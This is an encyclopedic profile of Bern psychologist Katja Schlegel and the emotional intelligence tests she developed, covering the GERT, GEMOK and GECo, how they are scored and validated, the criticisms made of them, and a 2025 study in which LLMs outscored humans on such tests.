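# Katja Schlegel: emotion psychologist and developer of emotional intelligence tests

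## Who is Katja Schlegel, and what does an emotional intelligence test measure?

Katja Schlegel is a psychologist at the University of Bern in Switzerland who builds tests of emotional intelligence and studies how people differ in recognising, understanding and managing emotions. The work drew attention outside psychology in May 2025, when *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reported that six large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, had outscored the human average on five such tests. Schlegel had helped write three of the five. A University of Bern press release, *Kann KI Emotionen besser verstehen als wir?* (2025) ("Can AI understand emotions better than we do?"), suggested that AI could be used in education, coaching and conflict management if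 experts supervise it. How much a high score means depends on the tests' questions and on who decided which answers are correct.

### Feelings with right and wrong answers

Psychologists use the term "emotional intelligence" (EI) for two different things. Ability EI is a set of skills that psychologists can test with right and wrong answers. Trait EI is how emotionally skilled people think they are, measured by questionnaire. Sommer (2024), in *Emotion Recognition Ability and Well-Being*, a Bern doctoral thesis that Schlegel supervised, traces the leading account of ability EI to Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, who treat it as the mental ability to reason soundly about emotions and use them to think better. Their model has four branches: perceiving emotions, using them to aid thought, understanding them and managing them.

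Researchers have never settled on one list. Newer versions of the model leave out the branch about using emotions to aid thought. Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023) argued in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement* for splitting the last branch into "emotion regulation", which is handling one's own feelings, and "emotion management", which is handling other people's. Schlegel also calls the whole set of skills "emotional competence", the usual term among the Geneva researchers.

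An invented item shows how an ability test works. Lena has prepared for months to present her team's results at a conference. On the morning of the talk, her manager gives the slot to someone else without giving a reason. What is Lena most likely to feel: anger, guilt, relief, pride or sadness? Anger scores one point, and any other answer scores zero. Psychologists call this format a situational judgment test because it describes a situation and asks which emotion, thought or action fits it best. It is one kind of performance-based test, a test that scores answers as correct or incorrect.

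A self-report questionnaire would try to measure the same skill by having people rate their agreement with a statement such as "I usually know what other people are feeling" on a scale from one to five. This is quick and cheap, but people who read others badly may not know that they do. Scherer and Scherer (2011) observed that many self-report instruments seem to assess social and emotional adjustment, or how well a person is getting along, rather than emotional skill. Performance-based tests avoid that problem, but few are in wide use, as Mortillaro and Schlegel point out.

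They also require a justification for which answers are correct, unlike sums. One reader will say that Lena would be sad because she lost something she valued, and another that she would be relieved if she dreads public speaking. Lena is fictional, so nobody can ask her how she feels. The item therefore needs a scoring key, which is the list of answers that count as correct together with the theory, expert judgment or data that justifies them.

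Appraisal theory provides one such justification. It holds that an emotion follows from how a person judges a situation. In Sommer's example, anger follows from the judgment that someone or something has blocked a goal. Lena's manager blocked her goal and gave no reason, so the keyed answer is anger. If a storm had cancelled the whole conference, the case for sadness would be stronger. A good item needs enough detail to distinguish anger from sadness.

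Other tests determine the correct answers differently. In the Situational Test of Emotion Management, one of the five tests in the LLM study, experts chose them. In one item, a man starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the test-taker picks the most effective of four responses, which include concentrating on the work, making an effort to talk to people, and leaving. Schlegel's own workplace test bases some of its correct answers on a theory of conflict management, and in Schlegel's emotion recognition test the correct answer is the emotion an actor was told to portray. But experts may share the habits of one culture or profession, a theory may be wrong, and an actor may portray an emotion badly. A simple majority vote would hardly be better, since test-takers who were more perceptive than most people would lose points.

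In a blunter example that the University of Bern gave journalists, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being congratulated for it. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to their superior, resent the colleague in silence or steal an idea back. The answer scored as correct is to talk to the superior. Plenty of people would rather raise the matter calmly with the colleague first, but that isn't one of the options, so the correct answer only has to be better than three poor ones.

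Someone who picks the calm answer on an EI test may still shout in a meeting. Sommer, Sokhn and colleagues, in *A Registered Report on transfer effects of emotion recognition training* (2026), cite a distinction that Fiori and colleagues draw between knowledge about emotions, which EI tests measure, and the efficient processing of emotional information in the moment, which researchers assess with attention tasks. On that view, a high score on an EI test shows that a person knows a lot about emotions, but not how well they use that knowledge under pressure.

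### From Geneva to Bern

At the start of her career, Schlegel wrote *Introducing the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test* with Grandjean and Scherer. The paper, which appeared online in December 2013, described the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test as the only widely used EI test of the time. They noted that critics had objected to its scoring procedure, the inconsistent way its parts grouped together statistically and its unclear relation to other measures.

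That paper came out of doctoral work at the Swiss Center for Affective Sciences, the University of Geneva's centre for research on emotion. Klaus Scherer and Didier Grandjean supervised the thesis, which Schlegel defended on 28 May 2013, according to the University of Geneva's *Dr. Katja Schlegel*. The centre and a European Research Council Advanced Grant to Scherer helped fund the research. In *Improving the measurement of emotion recognition ability*, Schlegel (2013) argued that existing tests were too far from real life and of unclear quality, and introduced the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test (GERT), which uses short videos with sound. Neither the Geneva profile nor the Bern staff page lists a first degree or the dates of any post.

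Schlegel then worked in Boston on an Early Postdoc.Mobility fellowship from the Swiss National Science Foundation, a public research funder. With Judith Hall and two other psychologists at Northeastern University, she studied whether people can learn to recognise emotions better. Schlegel, Vicaria and colleagues built TERA, a computer course of about 35 minutes, and described it in *Effectiveness of a short audiovisual emotion recognition training program in adults* (2017). The course first describes the signs of 14 emotions (those of sadness include a slow, low voice and a slouched posture) and illustrates each emotion with two clips. Trainees then watch 42 more clips and name the emotion in each. After a wrong answer they watch the clip again and make a second attempt, and after a second wrong answer they see the solution.

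Across four studies with 531 people in total, trained young and middle-aged adults did better than control groups at recognising emotions from faces, voices and video clips. The advantage on video clips was still there four weeks later. Adults aged 59 to 90 did not benefit from the training. The video test used different clips from the training but the same ten actors, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with those actors. Trained participants also did better on photographs and voice recordings from a separate, older set of tests, which suggests that familiarity doesn't explain all of the improvement.

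The training study lists Schlegel's affiliation as the Institute of Psychology at the University of Bern. *The Nomological Network of Emotion Recognition Ability* (Schlegel, Fontaine and Scherer, 2019) still lists the Social Interaction Laboratory at Northeastern. Journals can take years to print a paper, so neither article dates the move. Schlegel presented part of the training data at a conference in 2015, so some of the project took place in or before that year.

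The University of Bern's *PD Dr. Katja Schlegel* page gives Schlegel two titles, "PD" and "Lecturer". "PD" stands for *Privatdozentin*, a title for scholars who have completed a habilitation, the qualification after the doctorate that German-speaking universities use to certify independent research and teaching. At Bern, the habilitation confers the *venia docendi*, the right to teach a subject. PD is an academic title rather than a job, and the University of Basel, which has a similar system, expects holders to teach about two hours a week without pay. Sommer's thesis shows that Schlegel held the title by October 2024. "Lecturer" is Schlegel's post, although the Geneva profile translates it as "Senior Lecturer". The University of Bern's *Lecturer (tenure track) for Differential Psychology and Experimental Personality Research* gives some idea of what such a post involves; it describes a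 different lectureship in the same field, which requires six to eight hours of teaching a week besides research and thesis supervision.

Schlegel's group at Bern is the Emotional Competence in Analog and Digital Environments (ECADE) Lab. Besides developing tests, the lab studies how emotional skill affects well-being and social encounters such as conflicts, according to the University of Bern's *Research PD Dr. Katja Schlegel*. It also uses smartphone sensor data to measure personality and well-being, and examines whether app use predicts how people feel. Other research covers the transition to parenthood, styles of procrastination among students, and how well LLMs solve or write EI test items.

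Schlegel now leads a larger version of the Boston project, funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation, on the effects of emotion recognition training. The University of Bern advertised a position on the project, *Postdoc in Psychologie (80-100%)*, starting in April 2026. The project addresses the concern that trainees may only get better at the test. Sommer and colleagues knew of only two studies in healthy adults that had looked for effects on real-life outcomes. One was Schlegel's 2021 study, in which training led to more equal deals in negotiations and higher ratings of collaboration.

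In their new trial, the researchers plan to randomly assign about 230 people to either TERA or a control course that uses the same clips but directs attention to the actors' appearance. A camera will then track participants' gaze while they watch people talk about emotional events in their own lives. The researchers expect the TERA group to look longer at the speakers' eyes, judge the speakers' feelings more accurately and share those feelings more. A journal accepted the plan in May 2026, before data collection.

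The 2025 LLM paper lists a second affiliation for Schlegel, the Institute of Psychology of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Brno. The *Schlegel Katja* entry in ASEP, the academy's publication catalogue, credits four of Schlegel's papers to that institute, all from 2025. The 2026 trial plan lists only the Bern affiliation.

### Collaborators

Schlegel has rarely worked alone, and has often worked with the same few people. Scherer was most involved in the early years, as supervisor, grant holder and co-author of both the GERT and the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK). Grandjean co-wrote the GERT and had already worked with Scherer and Tanja Bänziger on a test that showed emotional expressions as still pictures, silent video, sound alone and video with sound.

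Marcello Mortillaro, a senior researcher at the Geneva centre, helped create the collection of 1,260 acted clips used as the source for the GERT. Mortillaro later wrote the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), the workplace test, with Schlegel and joined the LLM study. Johnny Fontaine worked with Schlegel and Scherer on five studies with 1,284 participants, which tested whether the GERT relates to other measures as a test of emotion recognition should.

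Hall had been studying differences between women and men in reading nonverbal cues since the 1970s, and in 2025 published a meta-analysis on the subject with Schlegel and S. D. Gunnery. Marianne Schmid Mast co-wrote the Workplace Interpersonal Perception Skill Test (2022) with Schlegel and others, and the two have also co-written studies of empathy, mental health and burnout in medical students.

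Schlegel and Fontaine are among the more than twenty researchers, led by E. R. Watkins, who reported the ECoWeB trials (2024). These two international randomised trials compared an emotional-competence app with a cognitive behavioural app and a self-monitoring app in young adults. One trial aimed to prevent depression and the other to promote well-being. A later analysis of the prevention trial, also listed by the University of Bern, found that even brief use of behavioural activation features, which encourage people to take up rewarding activities, predicted benefits for depression symptoms.

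Nils Sommer began working with Schlegel on AI-written test items in 2023 and is the second author of the LLM study. Sommer's thesis tested an assumption behind much of this research, that people who read emotions well are better off for it. It combined a diary study of 437 people, an experiment in which 152 people met a friendly or unfriendly stranger, and a study that followed 986 medical students for a year. Sommer found no direct link between emotion recognition and well-being overall. Medical students who recognised emotions better reported more social support and, through that support, fewer psychological symptoms, but also showed signs of regulating their own emotions slightly less well.

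## How does the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test work, and what has it shown?

The GERT shows people short clips of actors and asks which of 14 emotions each actor is expressing. Schlegel built her early career on this test, though it was not one of the five used in the LLM study. She and her colleagues designed it to correct several faults in earlier tests. Most of those tests used photographs of faces, sometimes with separate voice recordings, although in ordinary life people usually see and hear each other at the same time. They also covered few emotions. One widely used test, the DANVA, has 24 photographs and 24 voice recordings, and its only answer options are anger, fear, happiness and sadness. People who see a smile on such a test can pick happiness without much skill, because no other option is positive.

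Many of the older tests also had low internal consistency, meaning their items correlated only weakly with one another. Some researchers attributed this to the many different ways people can express even a single emotion.

### Choosing the clips

The clips come from the Geneva Multimodal Emotion Portrayals (GEMEP), the collection that Mortillaro helped create. Five men and five women, aged 25 to 57, acted out 18 emotions in clips lasting one to four seconds. In the clips used for the GERT, they speak one of two nonsense sentences that sound like real speech, so viewers have to rely on the face, body and tone of voice.

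Schlegel and colleagues first narrowed the collection to 520 clips of normal intensity that covered 14 emotions. Six are positive (joy, amusement, pride, pleasure, relief and interest), which makes it harder to guess by elimination. The others are anger, fear, despair, irritation, anxiety, sadness, disgust and surprise. Schlegel, Grandjean and Scherer report in *Unidimensional ability or a set of modality- and emotion-specific skills?* that the next step used responses from 28 psychology students, who had judged how believable each clip was and picked one or two words for the emotion. A clip qualified only if the students chose the intended emotion more often than any other. It also had to rank above the 30th percentile for its emotion on both recognition and believability. The researchers chose 108 of the qualifying clips.

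The GERT excludes clips that the students usually read as something other than the intended emotion. A correct answer therefore matches both the emotion the actor intended and the most common reading of the clip.

Next, 454 people, most of them from a German panel for online studies, started a session with all 108 clips. The researchers analysed the answers of the 295 who completed at least 100. They checked whether the clips for each emotion measured a single skill, and dropped eight that did not fit. For each emotion, they aimed to keep three clips by women and three by men, removing the easiest where they had too many. The final test has 83 clips, six for every emotion except despair, which has five. It takes 15 to 20 minutes.

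A short version, the GERT-S, has 42 clips and takes about ten minutes. The University of Geneva's *Geneva Emotion Recognition Test (GERT and GERT-S)* page lists ten languages, including Turkish, Chinese and Japanese, and offers the test to academic researchers who sign an agreement and describe their project. Schlegel and Mortillaro later reused GERT clips in the GECo, their workplace test.

### The Rasch model

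Schlegel and colleagues selected the clips with the help of the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty:

P(correct) = exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty))

A person's ability and an item's difficulty are measured on the same scale, where zero is the average ability in the sample. A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

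The easiest clip, which shows amusement, has a difficulty of −2.83. For a person of average ability, ability minus difficulty is 0 − (−2.83) = 2.83. Since exp(2.83) is about 16.9, the chance of a correct answer is 16.9/17.9, or about 94%. The hardest clip, which shows surprise, has a difficulty of 2.82. Since exp(−2.82) is about 0.06, the same person's chance of a correct answer is 0.06/1.06, or about 6%.

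Guessing among 14 options would be right 7% of the time, so the model's estimate for an average person on the hardest clip is slightly below chance. That can happen when an expression resembles another emotion. In Schlegel and colleagues' data, viewers labelled surprise as anxiety about 30% of the time and anger as irritation 42% of the time.

If the Rasch model fits, researchers can estimate a person's ability from the total score alone. Two people who each get 60 clips right receive the same estimate, even if the clips were different. All 83 clips fitted the model well enough by the usual standard.

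The average score was 67%. Reliability was .92, where 1 would mean no measurement error. But the GERT is fairly easy, with an average clip difficulty of −0.82. It measures people of below-average ability most precisely, so it is better at telling weak recognisers from average ones than good ones from excellent ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.47 to −0.53 for someone with an ability of −1, and is wider, from 0.37 to 1.63, for someone with an ability of 1.

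Schlegel and colleagues thought this might make the GERT useful for patients, who tend to recognise fewer emotions than healthy people. They also suspected that their sample was unusually good at recognising emotions. People who volunteer for an online emotion test may be interested in the subject, and some of those who gave up early may have found the test too hard.

### One ability or several?

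A single total score makes sense only if recognising different emotions, such as anger and relief, draws on much the same skill. *Emotion recognition* (Schlegel, Grandjean and Scherer, 2012) reports two studies of this question. The first used ten emotions, each presented as sound, silent video, still picture and video with sound. The second used the 14 emotions of the GERT.

The researchers could not rely on the percentage of correct answers for each emotion, because someone who answers "anger" to all 30 clips in a set gets full marks on the three anger clips. They used a score that also penalizes wrong uses of a label. For anger, they squared the number of correct answers, then divided by the number of anger clips times the number of times the person chose "anger". Someone who always answers "anger" scores 3²/(3 × 30) = 0.1, while someone who chooses it only for the three anger clips scores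 3²/(3 × 3) = 1.

With these scores, all 91 correlations between pairs of GERT emotions were positive, ranging from almost zero for fear and pleasure to .58 for anger and irritation. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) Schlegel and colleagues concluded that emotion recognition is probably one broad ability, made up of related skills for positive and for negative emotions, with extra links between similar emotions. In the doctoral thesis, Schlegel called this ability "essentially unidimensional" across emotions and senses. Most of the correlations are modest, though, so someone good at spotting fear may still be poor at spotting pride.

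### Negotiation, age and gender

A recognition test should also predict how people get on with others. For the thesis, Schlegel had people negotiate in pairs and found that the GERT predicted their performance more consistently than standard measures of emotional and cognitive intelligence. This is useful evidence because it is based on what people did rather than what they reported about themselves.

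In the five validity studies, Schlegel, Fontaine and Scherer found that people with higher GERT scores also did better on other tests of emotion recognition, emotional intelligence and cognitive intelligence. They described themselves as more empathic and open, were better adjusted socially, and had less trouble identifying and describing their own feelings. They also reported less anxiety but more neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions that usually goes along with anxiety. These last two results come from different samples, both small, so neither is firm.

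In the original sample, older people had lower total scores (a correlation of −.46 with age), and scores fell with age for nine of the 14 emotions. The decline was smaller for positive emotions than for negative ones, and there was no clear decline for sadness or despair. The researchers tested everyone only once, so they could not separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

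Women did slightly better than men, with a correlation of .13 between gender and total score. *Gender and Accuracy in Decoding Affect Cues* (Hall, Gunnery and Schlegel, 2025) combined 1,188 results from many different tests, covering 837,637 people, and found a correlation of .12. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 57% of the time.

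The gap was small but very consistent across countries, age groups and types of test, though it was not significant in some groups with health conditions. Hall and colleagues left out studies that reported only that the gender difference was "nonsignificant", because they expected most of the missing figures to favour women. Leaving them out may have made the average slightly too high, but the team wrote to hundreds of researchers for unpublished figures and found little sign of publication bias.

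### Are good recognisers happier?

Emotion recognition is not directly linked to well-being, but it may have subtler benefits. In the diary study *Accurate Emotion Recognition Does Not Make You Happier, but More Stable*, Sommer and Schlegel (2023) reported that good recognisers' moods varied less than other people's. Good recognition also seemed to soften the effects of maladaptive personality traits.

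Two opposing effects might explain the missing link. In *Social support and avoidance mediate positive and negative effects of emotion recognition*, Sommer, Carrard and colleagues (2025) found both in the 986 medical students. Besides the benefit through social support, students with higher GERT-S scores were more likely to say that they withdraw and hide when they face difficulties, and students who did so reported more burnout. The standardised effect on burnout was −.03 through support and .04 through avoidance, so the two roughly cancelled out.

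Both effects are tiny, and the evidence for the harmful one is weaker. The researchers measured avoidance with a single question, which they added in an exploratory analysis after their main one. The GERT-S also had an internal consistency of only .53 in this sample, perhaps because medical students are so similar to one another. Students who left the study had reported more depression and anxiety at the start, so the results may not hold for those who were struggling most.

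According to the "hypersensitivity hypothesis", one theory of the possible cost, people who read emotions well also react more strongly to unpleasant ones. Sommer (2024) found no support for this in the thesis studies. Sommer and colleagues still recommend that courses in emotion recognition also teach people how to use the skill well, for example through training in emotion regulation.

### Acted and real emotion

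Critics of tests like the GERT object that actors exaggerate. An actor with three seconds to portray despair may give a stereotyped version of it, while a friend in despair may talk calmly. A high score might then show only that someone knows the stereotypes.

In *Emotion Recognition from Realistic Dynamic Emotional Expressions Cohere with Established Emotion Recognition*, Israelashvili, Pauw and colleagues (2021) tested this with a different kind of task. Their Emotional Accuracy Test uses four two- to three-minute videos. In each, a young woman describes her own painful experience, such as a parent's illness. Each speaker rated how strongly she had felt ten emotions while telling her story. Test-takers rate the same emotions and score higher the closer their ratings are to hers.

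People who did well on this test also tended to do well on the GERT-S. The correlation was .59 among 74 Americans and .25 among 157 people in Britain, and the link remained when the researchers took vocabulary into account. The skill that the GERT measures is therefore related to reading real feelings, though it is less clear how closely. In the British sample, the two tests shared only about 6% of their variance. The American correlation is higher, but the researchers had excluded more than half of the original American sample, mostly for scoring below chance on at least one test. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Schlegel and others, which found an average correlation of just .15 between tests with posed expressions and tests with spontaneous ones.

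The Emotional Accuracy Test also has limits. All four speakers are women, each telling a negative story, and viewers can understand the words, so a good listener could score well without noticing the speaker's face. The speakers may also misjudge their own feelings. Neither test can establish what a person really felt, but with actors, researchers at least know which emotion was intended.

The GERT also allows only one label per clip, although real emotions often mix. *Development and Validation of a Multimodal Emotion Recognition Ability Test* describes a test built for Chinese culture in which people judge an emotion's intensity as well as its category. The category part still had low reliability, possibly because changing expressions do not fit neatly under single labels. The GERT may also be culturally limited, since all ten of its actors are white.

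### Emotion or vocabulary?

Hendel and Brysbaert (2026), in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, raised a more basic doubt about whether the GERT-S measures a social skill. They gave 227 English-speaking adults the GERT-S, three other tests of recognising or understanding emotions, tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and questionnaires about social life, loneliness, empathy and reading. If the GERT-S does measure a social skill, high scorers should report better social lives.

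Scores on the four emotion tests correlated with each other, but also with scores on vocabulary and general knowledge tests, so closely that several analyses could not separate the two groups of tests. The emotion tests were unrelated to self-rated empathy, social relationships and well-being. People with higher GERT-S scores reported less social confidence, with a correlation of −.30. Hendel and Brysbaert concluded that such tests mainly measure something close to cognitive intelligence.

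Schlegel would not dispute the link with intelligence, which also appeared in the five validity studies. Those who treat emotional intelligence as an ability expect it to overlap with other mental abilities, much as verbal and spatial skills overlap. The lack of a link with social life is more troubling. This may be partly because people judge their own social skills badly, and Hendel and Brysbaert acknowledge that all their measures of social life were self-reports. Confidence is also a poor measure of skill, since a person can be confident in company and still misread other people.

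Sample size matters too. Among the medical students, the correlation between GERT-S scores and emotional support was only .12, and a study of 227 people would miss a link that weak about half the time. However, this explanation means accepting that the link is too weak to predict much about any one person.

The negotiation study gives a better answer because it measured performance and compared the GERT with tests of cognitive intelligence. Few other studies have done both. Hendel and Brysbaert mention a study in which police officers who scored higher on a recognition test used force less often. The researchers had not measured intelligence, however, and the link was no longer significant once they accounted for officers' shifts and precincts. Hendel and Brysbaert recommend always giving a vocabulary test alongside an emotion recognition test, which would show whether the emotion test adds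 anything beyond the vocabulary test.

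## How do the later tests measure emotion knowledge and emotional skill at work?

Schlegel's later tests depend even more on language, because most of their questions are short written stories. In *The nomological network of emotion knowledge and emotion understanding in adults*, Schlegel and Scherer (2018) introduced the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK), which has no clips, because few standard tests measured how well healthy adults understand emotions.

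### Naming an emotion from its features

GEMOK draws on a theory that divides an emotion into five components: how a person appraises the situation, what they feel, what they want to do, what they express, and how their body reacts. A frightened person, for example, may sweat and want to run away. In the Features part of the test, people read the name of an emotion and judge how likely various features are to accompany it.

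In the Blends part, test-takers instead identify emotions from 20 vignettes, each about 100 to 140 words long. Each vignette describes someone who has two emotions, mixed together or one after the other. Test-takers use cues from the five components to choose the pair of emotion words that fits best. The LLM study used only this part.

In one item, Rachel goes to see her favourite band with her best friends. Before the music starts, she feels like singing and dancing, and she chats and laughs. When the singer performs her favourite song, her heart beats faster. She closes her eyes to lose herself in the moment and wishes it could last forever. The answer options are happiness and pleasure, joy and happiness, joy and pride, pleasure and interest, and joy and sadness.

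Schlegel and colleagues reprinted the item without marking the correct answer, but the cues favour happiness and pleasure. Rachel's urge to sing and dance is an action tendency and her laughter is an expression, and both fit happiness or joy. Closing her eyes to take in the song suggests pleasure, the enjoyment of something a person senses. She hasn't achieved anything to be proud of, she isn't trying to find anything out, and nothing has made her sad.

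Someone could still defend "joy and happiness". Choosing between the two pairs depends partly on how English speakers use the words "joy" and "pleasure", so the test can't fully separate knowledge of emotions from knowledge of vocabulary.

Schlegel and Scherer took the typical cues for each emotion from theory and from large cross-cultural studies. In four studies, both parts of GEMOK had good internal consistency, and people who scored well also tended to do well on tests of other emotional skills and cognitive ability. The validation sample for the final Blends test was 180 English-speaking workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, with an average age of 36.

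### Building a test from managers' stories

*The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo)* (Schlegel & Mortillaro, 2019; first published online in 2018) moved from emotions in general to emotions at work. Mortillaro favored a separate workplace test because people may behave quite differently at work and at home.

The researchers interviewed more than 40 managers at firms in Switzerland about times they had faced fear, sadness, anger or inappropriate happiness, such as pleasure at a colleague's failure. They turned these accounts into test questions, and emotion experts, other managers and members of the public helped check the answers, according to the University of Geneva. The finished test has 110 items and takes 50 minutes to an hour.

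| Subtest | Items | What people choose | Basis of the scoring key | Average score from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 42 | One of 14 emotions | Emotion the actor portrayed | 0.07 |
| Understanding | 20 | One of 14 emotions | Appraisal theory | 0.07 |
| Regulation | 28 | Two of four thoughts | Research on coping thoughts | 0.50 |
| Management | 20 | One of five actions | Conflict management theory | 0.20 |

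The recognition subtest is based on the GERT-S. In the understanding subtest, people read about someone else's situation at work and name the emotion. Mortillaro and Schlegel give the example of John, who is listening to an interesting presentation while the person next to him keeps interrupting with questions. The situation is moderately important to John, his neighbour is getting in his way without meaning any harm, and John can deal with it. In Scherer's version of appraisal theory, that combination produces irritation. The test also includes an anger item, so people have to distinguish irritation from anger.

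In the regulation subtest, people imagine themselves in a situation and choose the two thoughts they would be most likely to have. In one item, you have just finished an important project, and your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You could think that you should have been better organised, that bosses are never fully satisfied, that the client gave very positive feedback, or that your boss is always unfair and you should consider quitting if it continues.

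The scoring key comes from a list of coping thoughts that Garnefski and colleagues published in 2001. Accepting that bosses are hard to please and remembering the client's praise are adaptive, so they should reduce the bad feeling. Blaming yourself and blaming the boss are maladaptive. Two adaptive choices earn one point, one of each earns half a point, and two maladaptive choices earn nothing.

There are six ways to pick two thoughts from four. One pair earns 1, four earn 0.5 and one earns 0, so someone who chooses at random averages (1 + 4 × 0.5 + 0)/6 = 0.5, compared with only 0.2 on an item with five options and one correct answer.

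Raw scores on the GECo's regulation and management tests are not directly comparable, because guessing would average 0.50 on regulation and 0.20 on management. Simonet, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence?*, analysed the GECo answers of 821 students at an American university. The students averaged 0.56 on regulation, which is 12% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and 0.44 on management, which is 30% of the way.

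The regulation items had an internal consistency of .75, so the students weren't just guessing. They seem to have reported unhelpful thoughts they really have. The subtest asks about habits, and people can brood even when they know it doesn't help. The University of Geneva's *The Geneva Emotional COmpetence Test Manual v1.0* therefore defines a separate "knowledge" score that averages only the other three subtests.

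The management subtest covers managing other people's emotions. In one item, a colleague you get along well with tells you in tears that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. You can listen until he is calmer and risk being late, cancel the meeting and have coffee with him, tell him the meeting is too important to miss, bring him along to plan the handover with your supervisor, or cancel the meeting and start the handover at once.

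The five options represent five styles of handling conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. According to conflict management theory, which style works best depends on factors such as how much time there is and who has more power. Each style is correct in four of the 20 items, so someone who always chooses collaborating scores 0.2, the score expected by chance.

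Written scenarios leave out faces and voices. The 2022 Workplace Interpersonal Perception Skill Test (WIPS) instead uses videos, and test-takers work out the causes and implications of emotional situations.

### Does the GECo predict success at work?

Schlegel and Mortillaro tested the GECo in five studies with 888 people. Scores on the test predicted how well a sample of professionals did on computerised assessment-centre tasks, which simulate parts of a job. They also helped to explain differences in students' academic performance that another ability EI test did not.

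In the University of Geneva's press release of November 2018, Mortillaro went further, saying that people with more and better emotional skills have better work outcomes, even after accounting for cognitive intelligence and personality. The university also linked skill at regulating emotions to a slightly higher salary. But doing well in a simulation is not the same as doing well in a job, and the salary link doesn't show that emotional skill raises pay, because people with higher salaries may have fewer reasons to brood.

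In the American data, Simonet and colleagues compared students' GECo scores with their overall grades, collected almost two years later on average. The correlation was .17, so the GECo accounted for about 3% of the differences in grades. A short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, predicted grades slightly less well, with a correlation of .11. When the researchers took fluid intelligence and personality into account, students who were better at recognising emotions still got better grades, but those with higher regulation scores got slightly worse ones.

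In the press release, Schlegel also linked emotional intelligence to well-being. Among the American students, total GECo scores did not correlate with how well they felt their lives were going. Regulation scores correlated with it at .26, but this link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for personality.

Mortillaro said that emotional intelligence increases with age and experience, based on test-takers aged 20 to 60, and concluded that people can improve it. On the GERT, however, older people did worse. Both findings can be true if older people's higher scores on the written subtests outweigh their lower scores on the clips. But, as with the GERT, the age difference may come from differences between generations rather than from aging.

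*Conflict management 101* (Schlegel, de Jong and Boros, 2025) provides better evidence about behaviour at work. In this study, 108 Executive MBA students with experience as managers took a workplace EI test. The students then watched videos in which "employees" raised a conflict, such as a disagreement over working hours, and responded immediately on camera. Afterwards, 262 independent observers rated the recordings.

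Observers judged managers with higher EI scores, especially in emotion regulation and emotion management, to be warmer, more competent and better at handling the conflict. Perceived warmth and competence fully accounted for the link between EI and handling the conflict well. The managers had no list of answers to choose from, so the study suggests that people who do well on the test can also use their skill when they have to respond quickly.

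The employees were only on video, so there was no way to tell whether the conflict would have been resolved. The effectiveness ratings were observers' impressions, and observers who like a manager may give high ratings for everything. That could explain at least part of the close connection between the ratings of warmth, competence and effectiveness.

Employers can already use the GECo. The University of Geneva's *Geneva Emotional Competence Test* page offers it free for academic research and directs commercial users to a licensed version called EMCO4. By the 2018 press release, a company in Bern was marketing the GECo, and it was in use for recruitment and career guidance. Job applicants have more reason than research volunteers to choose answers that make a good impression. Someone who would think "my boss is always unfair" can easily see that another answer would look better, so the regulation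 subtest may partly measure how well applicants present themselves.

### Who decides which answers are correct?

Applicants must also be able to trust the scoring key. The original Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, the MSCEIT, scored each answer by the share of experts who chose it, so an answer chosen by 81% of them earned 0.81. Mortillaro and Schlegel argued in 2023 that this is a weak foundation, because it can be unclear who counts as an expert, and experts sometimes disagree. They wanted test developers to base their keys on theories of emotion instead. A theory provides a reason for each answer, which critics can at least check against evidence.

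Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (June 2025), objected to answer keys based on a single theory. Not everyone will agree that the theory is the best one, and even a good theory fits the evidence imperfectly, so some correct answers may be marked wrong. Mortillaro and Schlegel themselves mention a similar difficulty. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding uses Roseman's appraisal theory and the GECo uses Scherer's. The two theories list slightly different appraisals, so the same story could have different correct answers in different tests.

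The regulation subtest is especially open to this objection because acceptance is always right and blaming others is always wrong, whereas the best action in the management subtest depends on the situation. Mortillaro and Schlegel acknowledge growing evidence that the value of most regulation strategies depends on the situation. If a boss really is always unfair, thinking about quitting may be more sensible than accepting the treatment. Mortillaro and Schlegel also note that behaviour that breaks a norm and causes anger in one culture may be acceptable in another.

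Mayer and colleagues used what they call "veridical scoring" for the MSCEIT 2. Eight psychologists with published research in the field received manuals summarising the evidence, then discussed the items and agreed on answers as a group. The researchers removed items on which the experts could not agree. This method avoids dependence on one theory, but the answers still depend on who is on the panel. It may also remove some of the hardest questions, if those are the ones experts disagree on.

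The two approaches overlap, since the University of Geneva's page lists expert judgment and agreement among the general public, as well as theory, as criteria for the GECo's answers. Mortillaro and Schlegel also report that the GECo and GEMOK correlate highly with established tests, so changing the answer key might not greatly affect who scores well. These correlations don't show which answers are right, because different tests can share the same mistakes.

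### Do the four subtests measure one ability?

Mayer and colleagues also regard emotional intelligence as a single broad ability, which implies that its parts should correlate at about .60 or higher once researchers correct for measurement error. Most correlations between the GECo's parts are lower. In the American data, the statistically significant corrected correlations, including those with fluid intelligence, ranged from .24 to .63.

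Simonet and colleagues, including Schlegel and Mortillaro, examined this using factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest set of underlying abilities that can explain how scores go together. A model with one ability behind all four subtests and the intelligence test fitted badly, scoring .60 on an index where values above .90 count as adequate. A model with five separate but related abilities fitted almost perfectly.

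Recognition, understanding and management correlated with one another at about .35, and each was related to fluid intelligence. Regulation was unrelated to recognition, understanding and fluid intelligence, and only weakly related to management (.15). It was more closely linked to personality, with more neurotic students scoring lower (−.30). This makes sense if the regulation subtest measures how people usually think, while the other three measure what they know or can recognise.

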